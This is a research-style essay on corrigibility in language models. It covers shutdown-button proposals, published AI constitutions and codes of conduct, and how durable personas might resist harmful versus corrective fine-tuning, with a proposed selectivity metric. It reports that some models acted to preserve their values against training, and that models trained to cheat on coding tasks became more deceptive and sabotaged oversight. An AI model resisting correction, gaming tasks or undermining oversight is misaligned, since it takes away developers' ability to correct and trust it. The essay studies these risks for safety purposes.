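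Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press, and to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it created. None of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* proposed a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts changes through designated channels, without sacrificing performance.

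That work concerns agents with explicitly defined goals. Companies that train language models instead describe the trait in ordinary language. Under its constitution, Claude may object to a correction and refuse to join projects it finds morally abhorrent. But it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to stop a legitimate authority from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic wants Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, so that the trait doesn't depend on Claude accepting the arguments for it.

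The constitution also distinguishes developers from attackers. If someone steals Claude's weights, or if people inside Anthropic bypass its official processes, Claude no longer has to support their efforts to correct it.

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft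 had not yet used it in training.

### What a willing model can change

A model can resist correction through its actions, or its weights can be slow to change. Corrigibility directly addresses the first problem, and some models have already acted to preserve their values during training. *Corrigibility Research*, a reference page, also warns that trained corrigible behaviour may not persist in new situations or as models become more capable.

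Corrigibility helps much less when fine-tuning is slow to change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses the examples and the training program changes the weights, whether or not the persona would agree. For the same reason, a model's unwillingness to help someone who stole its weights wouldn't stop them from fine-tuning it.

A willing model could make reinforcement learning easier by producing more of the answers the developer wants to reinforce. Suppose a flattering model gives a candid answer 1% of the time. If it writes 16 answers to each request, only 15% of requests will have at least one candid answer to reinforce. If the model follows an instruction to stop flattering and gives candid answers 30% of the time, nearly every request will have one.

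The developer would still have to make candour the default, because it might disappear when the instruction is removed, as with inoculation prompting. The developer could collect candid answers with the instruction in place, then train the model on those answers with the instruction removed. Corrigibility would then help by supplying good examples, even if the weights were no easier to change.

### If corrigibility fades first

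This proposal fails if later training erodes corrigibility faster than it erodes the faults developers need to correct. Suppose corrigibility loses half its strength every 1,000 steps of unrelated training, while a flawed value loses half every 4,000. After 4,000 steps, about 6% of the corrigibility and 50% of the flaw remain.

Traits can fade at different rates, as the preferences for cheeses and for America did in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment. Some evidence also suggests that training can specifically damage a model's support for oversight. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, even though they showed no broad misalignment. Developers therefore need to test for corrigibility separately. These models had not received special training in corrigibility, so the result doesn't show whether such training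 would have protected them.

The exception for illegitimate controllers could also weaken the trait. A model might learn to treat unwelcome corrections as illegitimate, much as Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to interpret their rules narrowly. Removing the exception would avoid this problem, but the model would then have to cooperate with someone who stole it just as it would with its developer.

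No experiment seems to have measured whether the same durable persona resists both harmful and corrective training. Jagadeesh and colleagues included corrigibility among the traits they trained, but they then tested only harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o both harmful and corrective training, but they didn't compare a more durable persona with a less durable one.

To make that comparison, researchers could give a firm model and an ordinary model the same fault, then count the examples needed to corrupt each model and to correct the fault:

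$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{H_{\text{firm}} / H_{\text{ordinary}}}{C_{\text{firm}} / C_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of harmful examples needed to reach a given level of misbehaviour, and $C$ is the number of corrective examples needed to remove the fault. If the firm model needed 300 harmful examples and 120 corrective ones, and the ordinary model needed 100 of each, the selectivity would be $3 / 1.2 = 2.5$. If the firm model simply resisted all fine-tuning equally, the value would be about 1. The fault would have to be part of the persona that the training had made firm, since otherwise the test would measure how easily the old persona returns. Running the test with and without corrigibility in the character training would show whether that trait affects the result.

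A developer who can't correct the finished model may still be able to start again from a copy saved before the character training. This avoids overcoming the persona's stability, but the earlier the values were introduced, the more training the developer has to repeat. If the developer taught them throughout pretraining, as Minder and colleagues did with their reflections, removing them this way would mean repeating the pretraining. Customers who have only the finished model don't have this option, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
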